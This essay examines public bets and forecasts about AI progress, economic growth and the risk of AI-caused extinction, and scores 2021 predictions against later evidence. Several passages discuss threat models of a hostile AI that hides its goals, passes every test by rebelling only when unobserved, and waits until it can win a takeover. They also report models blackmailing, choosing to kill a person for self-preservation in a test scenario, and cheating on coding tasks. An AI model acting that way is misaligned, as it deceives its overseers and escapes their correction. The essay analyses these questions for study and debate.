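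Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, is only about the economy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan thinks AI will resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year up to the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

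Ignoring discounting, Karnofsky gains on average if he puts his chance of winning above one in six. The true threshold is probably higher, because an extra $5,000 would mean little to him in a world four times richer, and he might have trouble collecting it in a ruined one.

To quadruple in 20 years, output must grow about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Caplan could win even if growth accelerated sharply. Christiano expects the economy to double in four years at some point. If it did so between 2040 and 2044, after growing at 3% a year until then, it would end 2044 at about 3.2 times its 2024 size.

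Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories in space that AI systems run for their own purposes. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays, but one of three people Caplan has named will still declare a winner. The terms don't require AI to cause the change in output, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output and both men survived.

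| Bet | Deadline | Result that counts against the more doubtful side | Claim it mainly tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | 2025 contest | AI wins Olympiad gold | Powerful AI is coming soon; weakly, takeoff will be abrupt | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer | Start of 2026 or 2030 | At least two of seven milestones | Powerful AI is coming soon | Both conceded in 2023 |
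| Caplan and Barnett, exams | Early 2029 | AI does well in Caplan's exams | Powerful AI is coming soon | Deadline ahead; traders favoured Barnett |
| Caplan and Barnett, growth | 2043 | Explosive growth | AI will soon transform the economy | Deadline ahead; traders favoured Caplan |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | End of 2044 | GWP quadruples or halves | AI will soon transform the economy | Deadline ahead |

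### Why winning does not confirm doom

None of these bets tests whether powerful AI is hard to make safe, or whether failure would mean extinction, because people who expect AI to become very capable and stay under control also expect it to win medals and pass exams.

Christiano's announced update shows that a milestone can be a reason to worry more about doom without being a reason for people to agree more about what happens once somebody builds transformative AI. Suppose an Olympiad gold raises two observers' probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first thinks such AI would lead to doom one time in five, so her probability of doom from it rises from 5% to 8%. The second thinks it would do so 95% of the time, so his rises from about 24% to 38%.

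Barnett's bets are a real example of this. He lost one because he underestimated AI, and then bet against Caplan that AI would progress rapidly. In 2025 he and Besiroglu were still arguing against the case for doom. This was consistent, because the bet they had lost was about dates and test scores.

The gold bears on doom indirectly if it makes a hard takeoff more likely, since a hard takeoff would leave people less time to correct mistakes. Suppose an observer puts the chance of doom at 40% after a hard takeoff and 20% after a slow one. Raising the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, the largest shift Christiano had announced, would raise the total chance of doom from 26% to 30%. Nearly all of the remaining gap between 30% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty comes from the 40% and 20% estimates, which no Olympiad result bears on.

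## Why claims of doom resist resolvable bets

No AI bet settled so far has tested whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Critics blame the pessimists' theory, which they say makes few predictions about the years before doom. Pessimists and their defenders answer that the outcome may be easier to predict than the path to it, and that AI may behave well until it is strong enough not to. They add that both sides expect much the same near future, and that a pessimist has little to gain by winning a bet on doom.

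### The demand for earlier predictions

In 2024 MIRI set out a public campaign to stop the development of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett praised its honesty but made a complaint that critics have repeated since. He wrote that anyone whose model of the world supports sweeping claims with high confidence should also be able to use it to make new predictions about the time before doom. He said MIRI's researchers rarely did this, and that he knew of no major prediction of theirs that events had confirmed in 20 years.

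Barnett reconstructed their argument in four steps. Somebody builds an AI that is a single agent with its own long-term values. It quickly improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its values bear almost no relation to those its developers tried to give it. It therefore takes over and kills everyone. A former MIRI researcher accepted this as a quick summary, but said many of the details could change and the outcome would still be bad. Another reader thought Soares believed there were several separate routes to doom. Extra routes make doom more likely, but they also make the view harder to test, because a failed prediction about one route does not refute the others.

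Barnett asked for *novel* predictions, which rules out some of the successes credited to MIRI, such as the prediction that AI systems would find loopholes in the goals developers set them. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had described this behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its target and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted more of the same, so a correct prediction of this kind does not favour MIRI's theory over anyone else's.

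In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo had similarly asked Yudkowsky what his theory of consequentialism had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky uses the term to mean, roughly, the ability to choose actions by working out where they lead, and much of his case rests on it. He thinks any AI that can do sufficiently impressive things must plan this way, whatever its goals.

Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was confusing claims about the world with tools for reasoning. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world and led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody expects such a discovery from a reasoning tool like probability theory. He compared Ngo's request to asking Newton for a valuable object that calculus had produced. He said the proper question was how closely the real thing resembles the abstraction.

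Ngo replied that he could not yet address that question. Only Yudkowsky had the abstraction in his head, so Ngo could not check whether a claimed prediction followed from it. He would have the same problem if the investor George Soros told him that some event was a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they help to distinguish a precise concept from an evocative metaphor, just as bets help to distinguish forecasts from explanations made up afterwards.

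In one of his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence. Evolution shaped humans for life on the savannah, and the same ability to plan took them to the Moon. This suggests that planning ability carries over to new problems, but it was not an advance prediction, because everyone already knew about the Moon landings. Yudkowsky is right that a mathematical framework does not need to predict something new, as Newton's theory did with Neptune. But the claim that future AI will resemble an ideal planner closely enough to kill everyone is a claim about the world, like Newton's, so it was fair of Ngo to ask for such a prediction.

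Barnett and colleagues made the complaint more specific in November 2025. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also yields testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, rather than asking them to produce a hostile one. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues cannot tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting old claims or whether those claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

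They also compare the book to theology, because it reasons at length about ideal, immensely powerful beings and ends in a day of judgement. The comparison adds little to the complaint about testing. Engineers can reason reliably about bridges that do not exist yet because they have tested the physics on other structures. The question is whether Yudkowsky and Soares have comparable support for their reasoning.

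### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky has said that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a "cop-out", but it is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the final products of a reaction more easily than the unstable compounds that form on the way. A chess player who cannot guess Stockfish's next move can still be sure of losing to it, because the program is far stronger than any human. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and concluded that people could too, long before anyone had a working design.

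In each case, the forecaster has a reason to be confident about the outcome without knowing the path to it. Physicists know half-lives because they have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and Stockfish has beaten humans repeatedly. Barnett accepted the chemical example on these grounds. He said he had seen no argument that AGI leads to an equally predictable final state, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

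He found the chess comparison too vague to assess. It assumes that humanity and AI are two players in a game that only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone instead of just owning more. He accepted the argument from flight as showing that superhuman AI is possible and might be dangerous, but not as nearly enough to justify a probability of doom above 80%.

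A theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts something about what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Climate scientists forecast average temperatures for 2040 and 2070 as well as 2100, though they cannot say whether it will rain on a given day in 2100. A physicist who says that an atom has a 50% chance of decaying in its first minute can check this with a thousand such atoms. Yudkowsky's defence therefore excuses him from predicting the date of AGI or the design of next year's models, but it does not explain why his theory should have no distinctive consequences before the catastrophe it predicts.

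The path AI development takes can also change the outcome, as Yudkowsky has found. In his 2008 arguments with Hanson, he concentrated on AI that improves its own design. He later admitted that he had missed a more boring possibility, that developers would get powerful systems by using far more computing power. He told Ngo that his old argument was still correct but had been about the wrong subject. He had meant self-improvement to explain how far AI would go once it was good enough, but deep learning (training large neural networks on a great deal of data) produced impressive abilities before that stage.

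Ngo answered that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if its conclusion assumes nothing else will interfere. He said someone who learned in 2008 that an unforeseen AI revolution was coming should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding the danger. He thought the same caution should now apply to consequentialism. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution might well come before AGI, but said expecting it to bring one particular benefit was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

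Yudkowsky is right that an unknown surprise is not a reason to expect rescue. But surprises make every specific forecast less certain, and a forecast already close to 100% can fall much further than it can rise.

### Good behaviour below the threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between "before" and "after" also limits what good behaviour today can show, because an AI with hostile goals has no reason to attack while it is too weak to win. S.K., a reader who published a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, argued that AI systems may not try to escape or take over unless they know they can succeed. S.K. added that no existing model could survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing.

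On this view, a hostile AI that is too weak to win behaves much like a friendly one. Another reader imagined a developer who tests a series of systems and discards any that misbehave. One system considers rebellion only when it is certain that nobody is watching and that it would succeed, so it passes every test. The developer then trusts it to help train its successors.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second reason to discount the polite behavior of current chatbots. Developers keep training a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so that statement is very little evidence of what drives it. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning seriously without specific evidence for it.

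The example of a coworker's cookies is a good answer to anyone who treats the possibility of hidden motives as a reason to believe in them, but it is less helpful for estimating how likely such motives are. People trust the cookies because they know from a lifetime around other humans that very few poison their colleagues, and they have no such knowledge of superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares weaken their own position by citing current models' bad behaviour as evidence. An online appendix to their book lists six cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail, several that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is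 rare and all too human. S.K. mentions some odder cases, such as the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, and notes that Grok's outburst, which nobody had been trying to provoke, followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

It may not matter much whether these drives are called human or alien. As one reader told Barnett and colleagues, a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because his preferences would differ from everyone else's. It matters more that evidence must be able to count both for and against a view. Suppose the doom view gives a 30% chance of alarming incidents in a given year and a rival view gives 10%. If the incidents happen, the odds in favour of the doom view triple, and if they don't, the odds should be multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In this example, a quiet year is weaker evidence than an alarming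 one, but it still counts against the doom view. One critic suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would be just as sure of doom if none of the six cases had happened, which would mean that the cases are not among their reasons for believing in it.

A pessimist could consistently use both misbehavior and apparent improvement as evidence by predicting that models will misbehave clumsily while they have strange drives and little cunning, then appear to improve once they can tell when people are testing them. But she has to make this prediction before the improvement comes, or it will look exactly like the success of safety training.

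Experiments in simulated worlds may not help either. Another of Barnett's critics considered the claim that an AI that pursues almost any goal hard enough will end up killing everyone. Even if this is true of the real world, the critic argued, it will usually be false in a simple simulation for uninteresting reasons. The simulation may contain no humans, or nothing that the AI could gain by harming them. If it does contain simulated humans, the designer can probably write a short formula for whether they are dead and add a large penalty if they are. A simulation rich enough to rule out these easy solutions would be too complicated for mathematical proof, and no current AI could pursue a goal in it thoroughly enough to test the claim. The critic concluded that the lack of experimental support should neither lower nor raise anyone's probability of doom.

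The decisive test cannot be repeated, but Barnett and colleagues expect many partial tests before it. They compare AI to humans whom scientists make more intelligent over many generations, which would give everyone time to notice problems and adjust. A defender of the book replied that current systems do teach us something, but the main lesson so far is that they keep misbehaving in unexpected ways even while the problem is easy. The usefulness of partial tests depends on the gap in capability between the strongest AI that tries to take over and fails and the first that succeeds. People have long disagreed about the size of this gap in the debate over takeoff, and tests on today's models don't measure it.

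### Two views that expect the same future

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky repeatedly found that they expected similar things over the next few years, and the same problem affects people whose views are much further apart. Barnett puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20% this century, but only about 1% in the next five years. A pessimist who is almost certain of doom but expects it in the 2040s might also say 1%, so the two could not bet against each other on extinction before the end of the decade.

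Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his detailed forecasts of AI, argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so if the doom view and its rival make the same predictions until it is too late, it makes no sense to hold this against only one of them. He complained that when MIRI said AGI was coming and would kill everyone, everyone else denied both claims. As evidence for the first claim built up, they accepted it and declared the second unfalsifiable.

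Another defender of the pessimists used the analogy of a dog in a burning room. If one person says the fire will grow and kill the dog and another says it will go out, they can test their predictions within minutes. If the second person also expects the fire to grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, they can't test their disagreement until the end. A critic replied that people would want an astronomer who foresaw a deadly asteroid to show them where to look for it, and would want a prophet of divine punishment to perform a smaller miracle first. He said that people who don't ask for such evidence end up joining cults.

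Both comparisons assume an answer to the question. People already know what fire does to dogs, but superhuman AI's effect on people has not been observed. Most religious prophets of doom have been wrong, but they could not cite a rapidly improving machine as evidence. The fire comparison still shows that credit for a prediction depends on whom the predictor is compared with. People who predicted powerful AI early deserve more credit than those who dismissed the idea, but no more than enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also predicted it and expected it to go well.

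Some readers rejected Kokotajlo's symmetry. One argued that Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the claim that he will not come again, but no number of ordinary days could refute the claim that he will. Kokotajlo answered that ordinary days do count against the claim that he will, but very slowly. For instance, if a believer gives the return a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, about 693 uneventful years would halve the odds in favour of the belief.

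This works for a claim that gives some probability to every year, but not for the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares, which is about what happens *if* somebody builds superhuman AI. A year in which nobody builds it is no evidence against that claim. The same reader found another kind of safe prediction in a 2007 MIRI essay, which suggested that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and cure cancer. These ideas have aged well, but if the models of 2025 had lacked charisma, that would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

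Part of this dispute is about the word "falsifiable". Barnett used it in its usual sense, while Kokotajlo applied it to a relation between two theories, which would be better called indistinguishable for now. Kokotajlo is right that evidence both sides predicted cannot favour Barnett. But the people who hold two views can differ in how much they risk, since someone who gives one outcome 90% stands to lose more than someone who gives two outcomes 50% each.

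Kokotajlo accepted that it is fair to judge people by how much they risk. Fortune-tellers avoid saying anything their listeners don't already expect, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By this standard, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made many specific forecasts. Kokotajlo describes those views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He puts the chance of extinction below 50% and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. His example counts against the claim that a belief in likely doom leaves nothing to predict beforehand.

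Pessimists and gradualists do expect some different things in the period before doom. Soares suggested in 2021 that one crux was whether people would have a fairly long period to study AI that was not yet dangerous and learn to make its successors safe. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually into real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Neither suggestion comes with a date or a measure, but people can work on adding them.

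### What a pessimist gains by winning

The problem of payment greatly narrows the possible terms of a bet. Beneath a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, Vasco Grilo, who had already made the €10,000 bet with Colbourn, offered to bet against anyone who expected transformative AI soon. A reader wanted the money in advance, reasoning that by the time such AI arrived, people would be either dead or enjoying limitless abundance.

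Under the terms they discussed, Grilo would pay $1,000 immediately, and the reader would repay $2,000 at the end of 2034, multiplied by the growth of a worldwide share fund. The reader could put the $1,000 into the same fund, so the growth cancels out. The reader would gain on average only if there was more than a 50% chance that money would have stopped mattering by the end of 2034. Since the reader's median date for this was around 2035, the expected gain was close to zero, and the reader put off the decision. Even a completed bet would have provided little evidence about doom, because the reader would have been equally happy to take it if abundance was certain.

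Winning a bet may not bring a pessimist much credit. One moderate pessimist predicted that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs would arrive before any deadly one. He doubted that being right would make anyone take his fears more seriously. He was probably correct, since many optimists make the same prediction.

But this explains the shortage of bets much better than the shortage of forecasts. Barnett had asked only for predictions, which require no stake and can earn their author credit within a year or two. Someone trying to persuade governments to stop AI has an unusually strong reason to want that credit while there is still time to use it.

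Yudkowsky has sometimes chosen not to give numbers. In 2021 Ngo asked him how likely it was that an unforeseen development, which Yudkowsky calls a miracle, would save humanity. Yudkowsky said he did not find probabilities especially helpful there and would probably not publish one if he had it. When Ngo pressed him, he said it was less than 10%. He also thinks that anyone who knows how AGI might be built should keep quiet about it. That is a reasonable motive for withholding designs, but he could still forecast how often next year's models will deceive their users.

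### How much a reassuring year should count

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 90%) in favour of the doom view over a more hopeful rival. Each year she checks whether AI models are better behaved than the year before. Under the rival view, the chance of this is 90% every year. The table shows what happens when the chance under the doom view varies.

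| Doom view's probability of better behaviour | Odds for doom after one better year | After three better years | After one year without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 80% | 8 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 45 to 1 |

In the first row, both views give the same prediction, so the observer learns nothing. In the last row, each better year multiplies her odds of doom by 0.5/0.9. Three better years reduce them from 9:1 to about 1.5:1, which lowers her probability of doom from 90% to about 61%. A single bad year would instead multiply the original odds by 0.5/0.1 and raise her probability from 90% to almost 98%.

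A pessimist who expects AI to behave well while it is below the threshold belongs in the first row. She doesn't have to change her mind when models improve, but she also can't become more confident when they get worse. A pessimist who wants bad years to count as evidence belongs in one of the lower rows, and must become somewhat less confident after good years. The calculation also assumes that each year is an independent test. If one new training method caused all three improvements, they should count for less than three separate pieces of evidence.

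This arithmetic also applies to a view that permits every outcome, because it has to divide its probability among them. Suppose it assigns 10% to each of ten results, while a rival view assigns 60% to one of them and splits the rest equally among the other nine. If that one result happens, the odds shift 6 to 1 in favour of the rival view. If any other result happens, they shift by only 2.25 to 1 in favour of the permissive view. A forecaster can avoid this risk by giving no probabilities, but then nothing that happens before the end can support her view either.

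Another critic of MIRI applied this reasoning to its history. He thought its researchers had grown more confident over the years. He argued that if observations had caused this, those observations must have been more likely on MIRI's view than on others. Different observations would then have made MIRI less confident, so its theory was already testable. One pessimist replied that people can also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do. He said he had become more pessimistic partly because other people kept giving bad reasons for their hopes about AI safety, and he therefore predicted that there would still be no clear theory of how to make AI safe. Barnett and colleagues would probably agree with that prediction, though, since they credit the improvement in language models to years of patching and not to any such theory.

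When readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues discussed whether Yudkowsky's income gave him a reason to keep predicting doom, he replied that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. In 2001 he realized that making AI safe might take deliberate work, and in the early 2020s he announced that he did not expect the technical research to be finished in time. The second change reflected his judgement of the field's pace, which other people can also observe. It shows that some of his views respond to events, although slow research does not show that failure would kill everyone.

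### What high confidence has to rest on

A claim that is hard to check may still be true. If being hard to check counted against the claim that AI will kill everyone, it would count equally against the claim that AI won't. One of Barnett's readers suggested that a claim is suspicious when it is hard to check but people make it with high confidence. Without distinctive predictions, that confidence can come only from the arguments and the prior (the probability assigned before looking at the evidence).

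People choose their priors by comparing AI with other cases. Barnett starts low because humanity has survived a long history of new technology. A critic asked what law of nature prevents something from happening tomorrow just because it has not happened yet. A reader who disagreed with Barnett and colleagues preferred a comparison with our ancestors, who were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. The first comparison suggests a low probability of doom and the second a much higher one, and we cannot determine which is more apt by observing current AI.

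The most important argument is about whether training gives an AI the goals its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like how a human brain learns, and argue that a child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. countered that cultures have been far less successful at preventing extramarital sex.

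A reader gave Barnett and colleagues a better reply, which was that developers choose only a fairly simple measure of success and a rule for updating the network, rather than each connection. Both would easily fit into a strand of DNA. Barnett and colleagues do show that evolution is a poor model of how training works. But precise control over a network's connections gives precise control over its goals only if somebody knows which connections produce which goals. The argument for alien goals is therefore plausible but unproven, which is much less than near-certainty requires.

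A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can be much less likely than any one of them. If doom needs all four of the steps that Barnett described, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the probability of doom is about 66%. To reach 95%, each step would need a probability of nearly 99%. Separate routes to doom would raise the total probability, as Soares is said to believe. Three independent routes at 66% each would together give about 96%. But if all three assume that training produces goals hostile to human survival, they are not independent, and a mistake about goals would undermine all of them.

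Much of the policy dispute does not depend on near-certainty of doom. S.K. argued that nobody should build a superintelligence that had a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80% was utopia. Barnett's estimate for the century reaches 20%, but he would still go ahead because he expects AI to save and improve a great many lives and doubts that a pause would make it much safer.

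## How the near-term forecasts of both sides have fared

Christiano and Yudkowsky made many forecasts in 2021 while looking for a bet, and there are now five years of evidence on most of them. Hardly any included a probability, so nobody can convert the results into bits of credit, as Christiano did for the Olympiad bet. Observers can only compare each result with the threshold in the forecast and judge whose view made that result more likely.

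| Forecast from September 2021 | Threshold | Record to autumn 2026 | Favours | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" | They speed up coding "very significantly" before the end | Steady gains; engineers at two leading companies work perhaps 1.6 times as fast | Christiano, slightly | Takeoff |
| Christiano: Codex's income grows smoothly | Starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | A rival tool passed $500 million a year in 2025 | Yudkowsky, slightly | Mainly timelines |
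| Christiano: vast investment comes before the main danger | Trillions of dollars on AI research, chips and data centres | Four companies plan about $725 billion for 2026, for all purposes | Christiano so far | Takeoff |
| Yudkowsky: investment and revenue on that scale are "pretty darn prohibited" | Trillions of dollars for each | Neither has reached $1 trillion a year | Not refuted, but the trend is against him | Takeoff |
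| Christiano: AI automates AI research gradually | The whole field moves twice as fast | Not reached; AI's share of the work is rising quickly | Christiano, slightly | Takeoff |
| Christiano: no "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input" before fast growth | GWP doubles in four years | AI is close to this, and growth is ordinary | Yudkowsky, if it holds | Takeoff |
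| Christiano: better methods cut the computing power a task needs only slowly | By less than a factor of two a year | About a factor of three a year, on one estimate | Yudkowsky | Timelines, and weakly takeoff |
| Christiano: Nvidia falls relative to other companies exposed to AI | The next couple of years | Nvidia doubled while TSMC fell | Neither | Neither |
| Yudkowsky: world output stays near trend until the end | 10% growth in a year would look like Christiano's view | 3% to 4% a year | Neither yet | Takeoff |
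| Yudkowsky: regulation blunts AI's economic effect | None | The effect on output is small, but the cause is unclear | Unclear | Takeoff |

### Investment and revenue

In his boldest forecast, Christiano expected AI to attract trillions of dollars of investment before it could take over, including hundreds of billions from Google alone. He thought its revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that all of this sounded prohibited on his model.

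Companies now spend huge sums, but on much more than AI research. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. The four plans together come to roughly 0.6% of world output. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. That looks like Christiano's figure for Google, but the money also pays for data centres that run search, video and other companies' software.

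Revenue is further from the threshold of $2 trillion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue was above $65 billion. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annual recurring revenue is about $135 billion, less than a tenth of the threshold.

So the event Yudkowsky's model ruled out has not yet happened. But he also said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than one of TSMC's chip factories, which cost roughly $20 billion each. His ratio of 20 to 1 for a $10 trillion project can be used to roughly score smaller projects. Suppose the ratio rises in a straight line on a log-log plot, from 1 at $50 billion, where he thought the evidence for Christiano would begin, to 20 at $10 trillion. A $200 billion project would then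 favour Christiano by about 2.2 to 1, or 1.1 bits, about as much as the Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky. This overstates the evidence for Christiano, because the $200 billion counts everything Alphabet builds in a year as one AGI project.

The growth in spending also fits Christiano's view. Spending has risen in large steps, each visible in advance, and not in the sudden leap to $1 trillion that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky. Christiano expected buyers to bid up the price of inputs "crazily", and something like this is happening to memory chips. According to S&P Global (2026), between March and August analysts raised by 50% their forecasts of the manufacturer Micron's 2027 revenue from one main type of memory. They raised their profit forecasts by more because prices had gone up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that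 the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's argument that the fatal system might come from an area of research that investors had overlooked. But such an area is harder to find when companies have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend and can try many approaches at once.

### Codex and Nvidia

Christiano made a smaller forecast about Codex, that its income would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would keep it below $160 million four years later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a September 2025 announcement that Claude Code, Anthropic's competing coding tool, was earning over $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. That income was more than three times Christiano's ceiling for Codex.

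Yudkowsky would probably have won the bet he offered against this forecast. He had also said that if he bet on a jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots. That was a good choice, but he deserves only a little credit for it, because stagnation would not have surprised him either.

The growth of whole companies looks smoother, as gradualists expect, though it has been faster than Christiano expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and then to the reported $70 billion. This growth passes the looser of the two tests of smoothness that Christiano proposed for machine translation, since revenue has grown each year by a factor closer to two than to ten. It fails the stricter test because revenue has more than tripled each time.

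Christiano's forecast about Nvidia failed. Two years after the conversation, Nvidia's shares had roughly doubled in value and TSMC's had lost about a quarter. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were at about eight times their September 2021 price and TSMC's at about two and a half times. Christiano thought competition would erode Nvidia's markup, but the company's accounts show its gross margin rising from about 65% of revenue in the year to January 2022 to 75% three years later. That means its prices went from nearly three times its production costs, on average, to four times. He called the erosion "eventual", so it may still happen.

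Christiano correctly predicted that demand for AI would rise sharply, but he was wrong about which company would keep the profits. Yudkowsky made no counterprediction, so the outcome doesn't count in his favor.

### How much AI research AI now does

Christiano's account of takeoff begins with AI doubling the speed of AI research, which has not happened yet. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made research engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. AI research as a whole has sped up less than the engineers' work, because researchers must wait for computing power to run their experiments.

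Reasonable evidence suggests that AI assistants started out bad and have slowly improved. In a randomized trial of tools from early 2025, the research organisation METR found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled coding speed. The two results come from different settings, and the survey may overstate the speedup, since developers in METR's trial wrongly believed AI had made them faster. Redwood Research's estimate falls between the two results.

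Anthropic's own measures have risen much faster. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company wrote that Claude produced over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A measure with a cut-off can jump while the ability behind it improves steadily, just as a class's pass rate can jump when the average mark edges past the pass mark, so such a rise does not necessarily mean that Claude has crossed one of Yudkowsky's thresholds.

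The strongest evidence for Christiano here is simply that companies are using AI throughout their research. This makes unlikely a scenario that Yudkowsky had said would not surprise him, in which the decisive prototype appears before AI has automated much research, either because earlier versions were useless for it or because big companies had not adopted them.

Another of Christiano's statements has held up poorly. When Yudkowsky asked what could not happen before gross world product doubled in four years, Christiano mentioned automated researchers that could run 2020-era machine-learning experiments without human input. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful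 tasks lasting four to eight hours. But those were 2026 tasks, and 2020 experiments are usually easier. If AI cannot yet do what Christiano described, it is probably close, and the world economy shows no sign of a four-year doubling. He did allow that such things might happen at the start of the doubling, so he could still be right if growth speeds up sharply soon.

### Are the capability curves smooth?

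Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The highest score on it rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The top score has continued to rise at roughly that rate since.

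The graph looks like two fairly straight lines with a bend between them. Gradualists can point out that no single model leapt far ahead of the others, and that Christiano always expected progress to accelerate. Yudkowsky can reply that the trend's slope nearly doubled, which nobody extrapolating the line in 2023 would have foreseen. He might well have won the bet he wanted, on upward breaks in a large collection of trends. The index is also an average of the kind he distrusts.

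In 2021, Cotra and Christiano said a break in the trend would favor Yudkowsky most if models improved much faster *for their size*, because faster progress over calendar time may only mean that companies are spending more. There is some evidence of such a break. AI Futures Project guessed in early 2026 that no leading company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Outsiders also suspect that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were all built on the same base model. If so, much of the progress in 2025 came from better training of models that were not much bigger. The companies keep these details secret, and AI Futures Project stresses how unsure it is.

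This result also partly supports Christiano's view. Developers now train language models to solve problems in addition to predicting text. This adds a new objective to a familiar design, which is closer to what he expected than to the large design change Yudkowsky predicted.

He did worse on the efficiency of training. In 2021 he predicted that the computing power needed for a given result would fall by less than a factor of two a year on most tasks. Yudkowsky expected software to matter increasingly relative to hardware as AGI approached, and thought this would show up early. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's long forecast, which found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing but had expected methods to improve by 30% a year. The true figure was 200%, meaning that the same computing power achieved three times as much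 each year. The retrospective also warns that such estimates vary tenfold with the task, and that Cotra had taken hers from an easy one. Still, this is one of the few cases where Yudkowsky predicted the direction of a trend before AGI and the evidence supported him.

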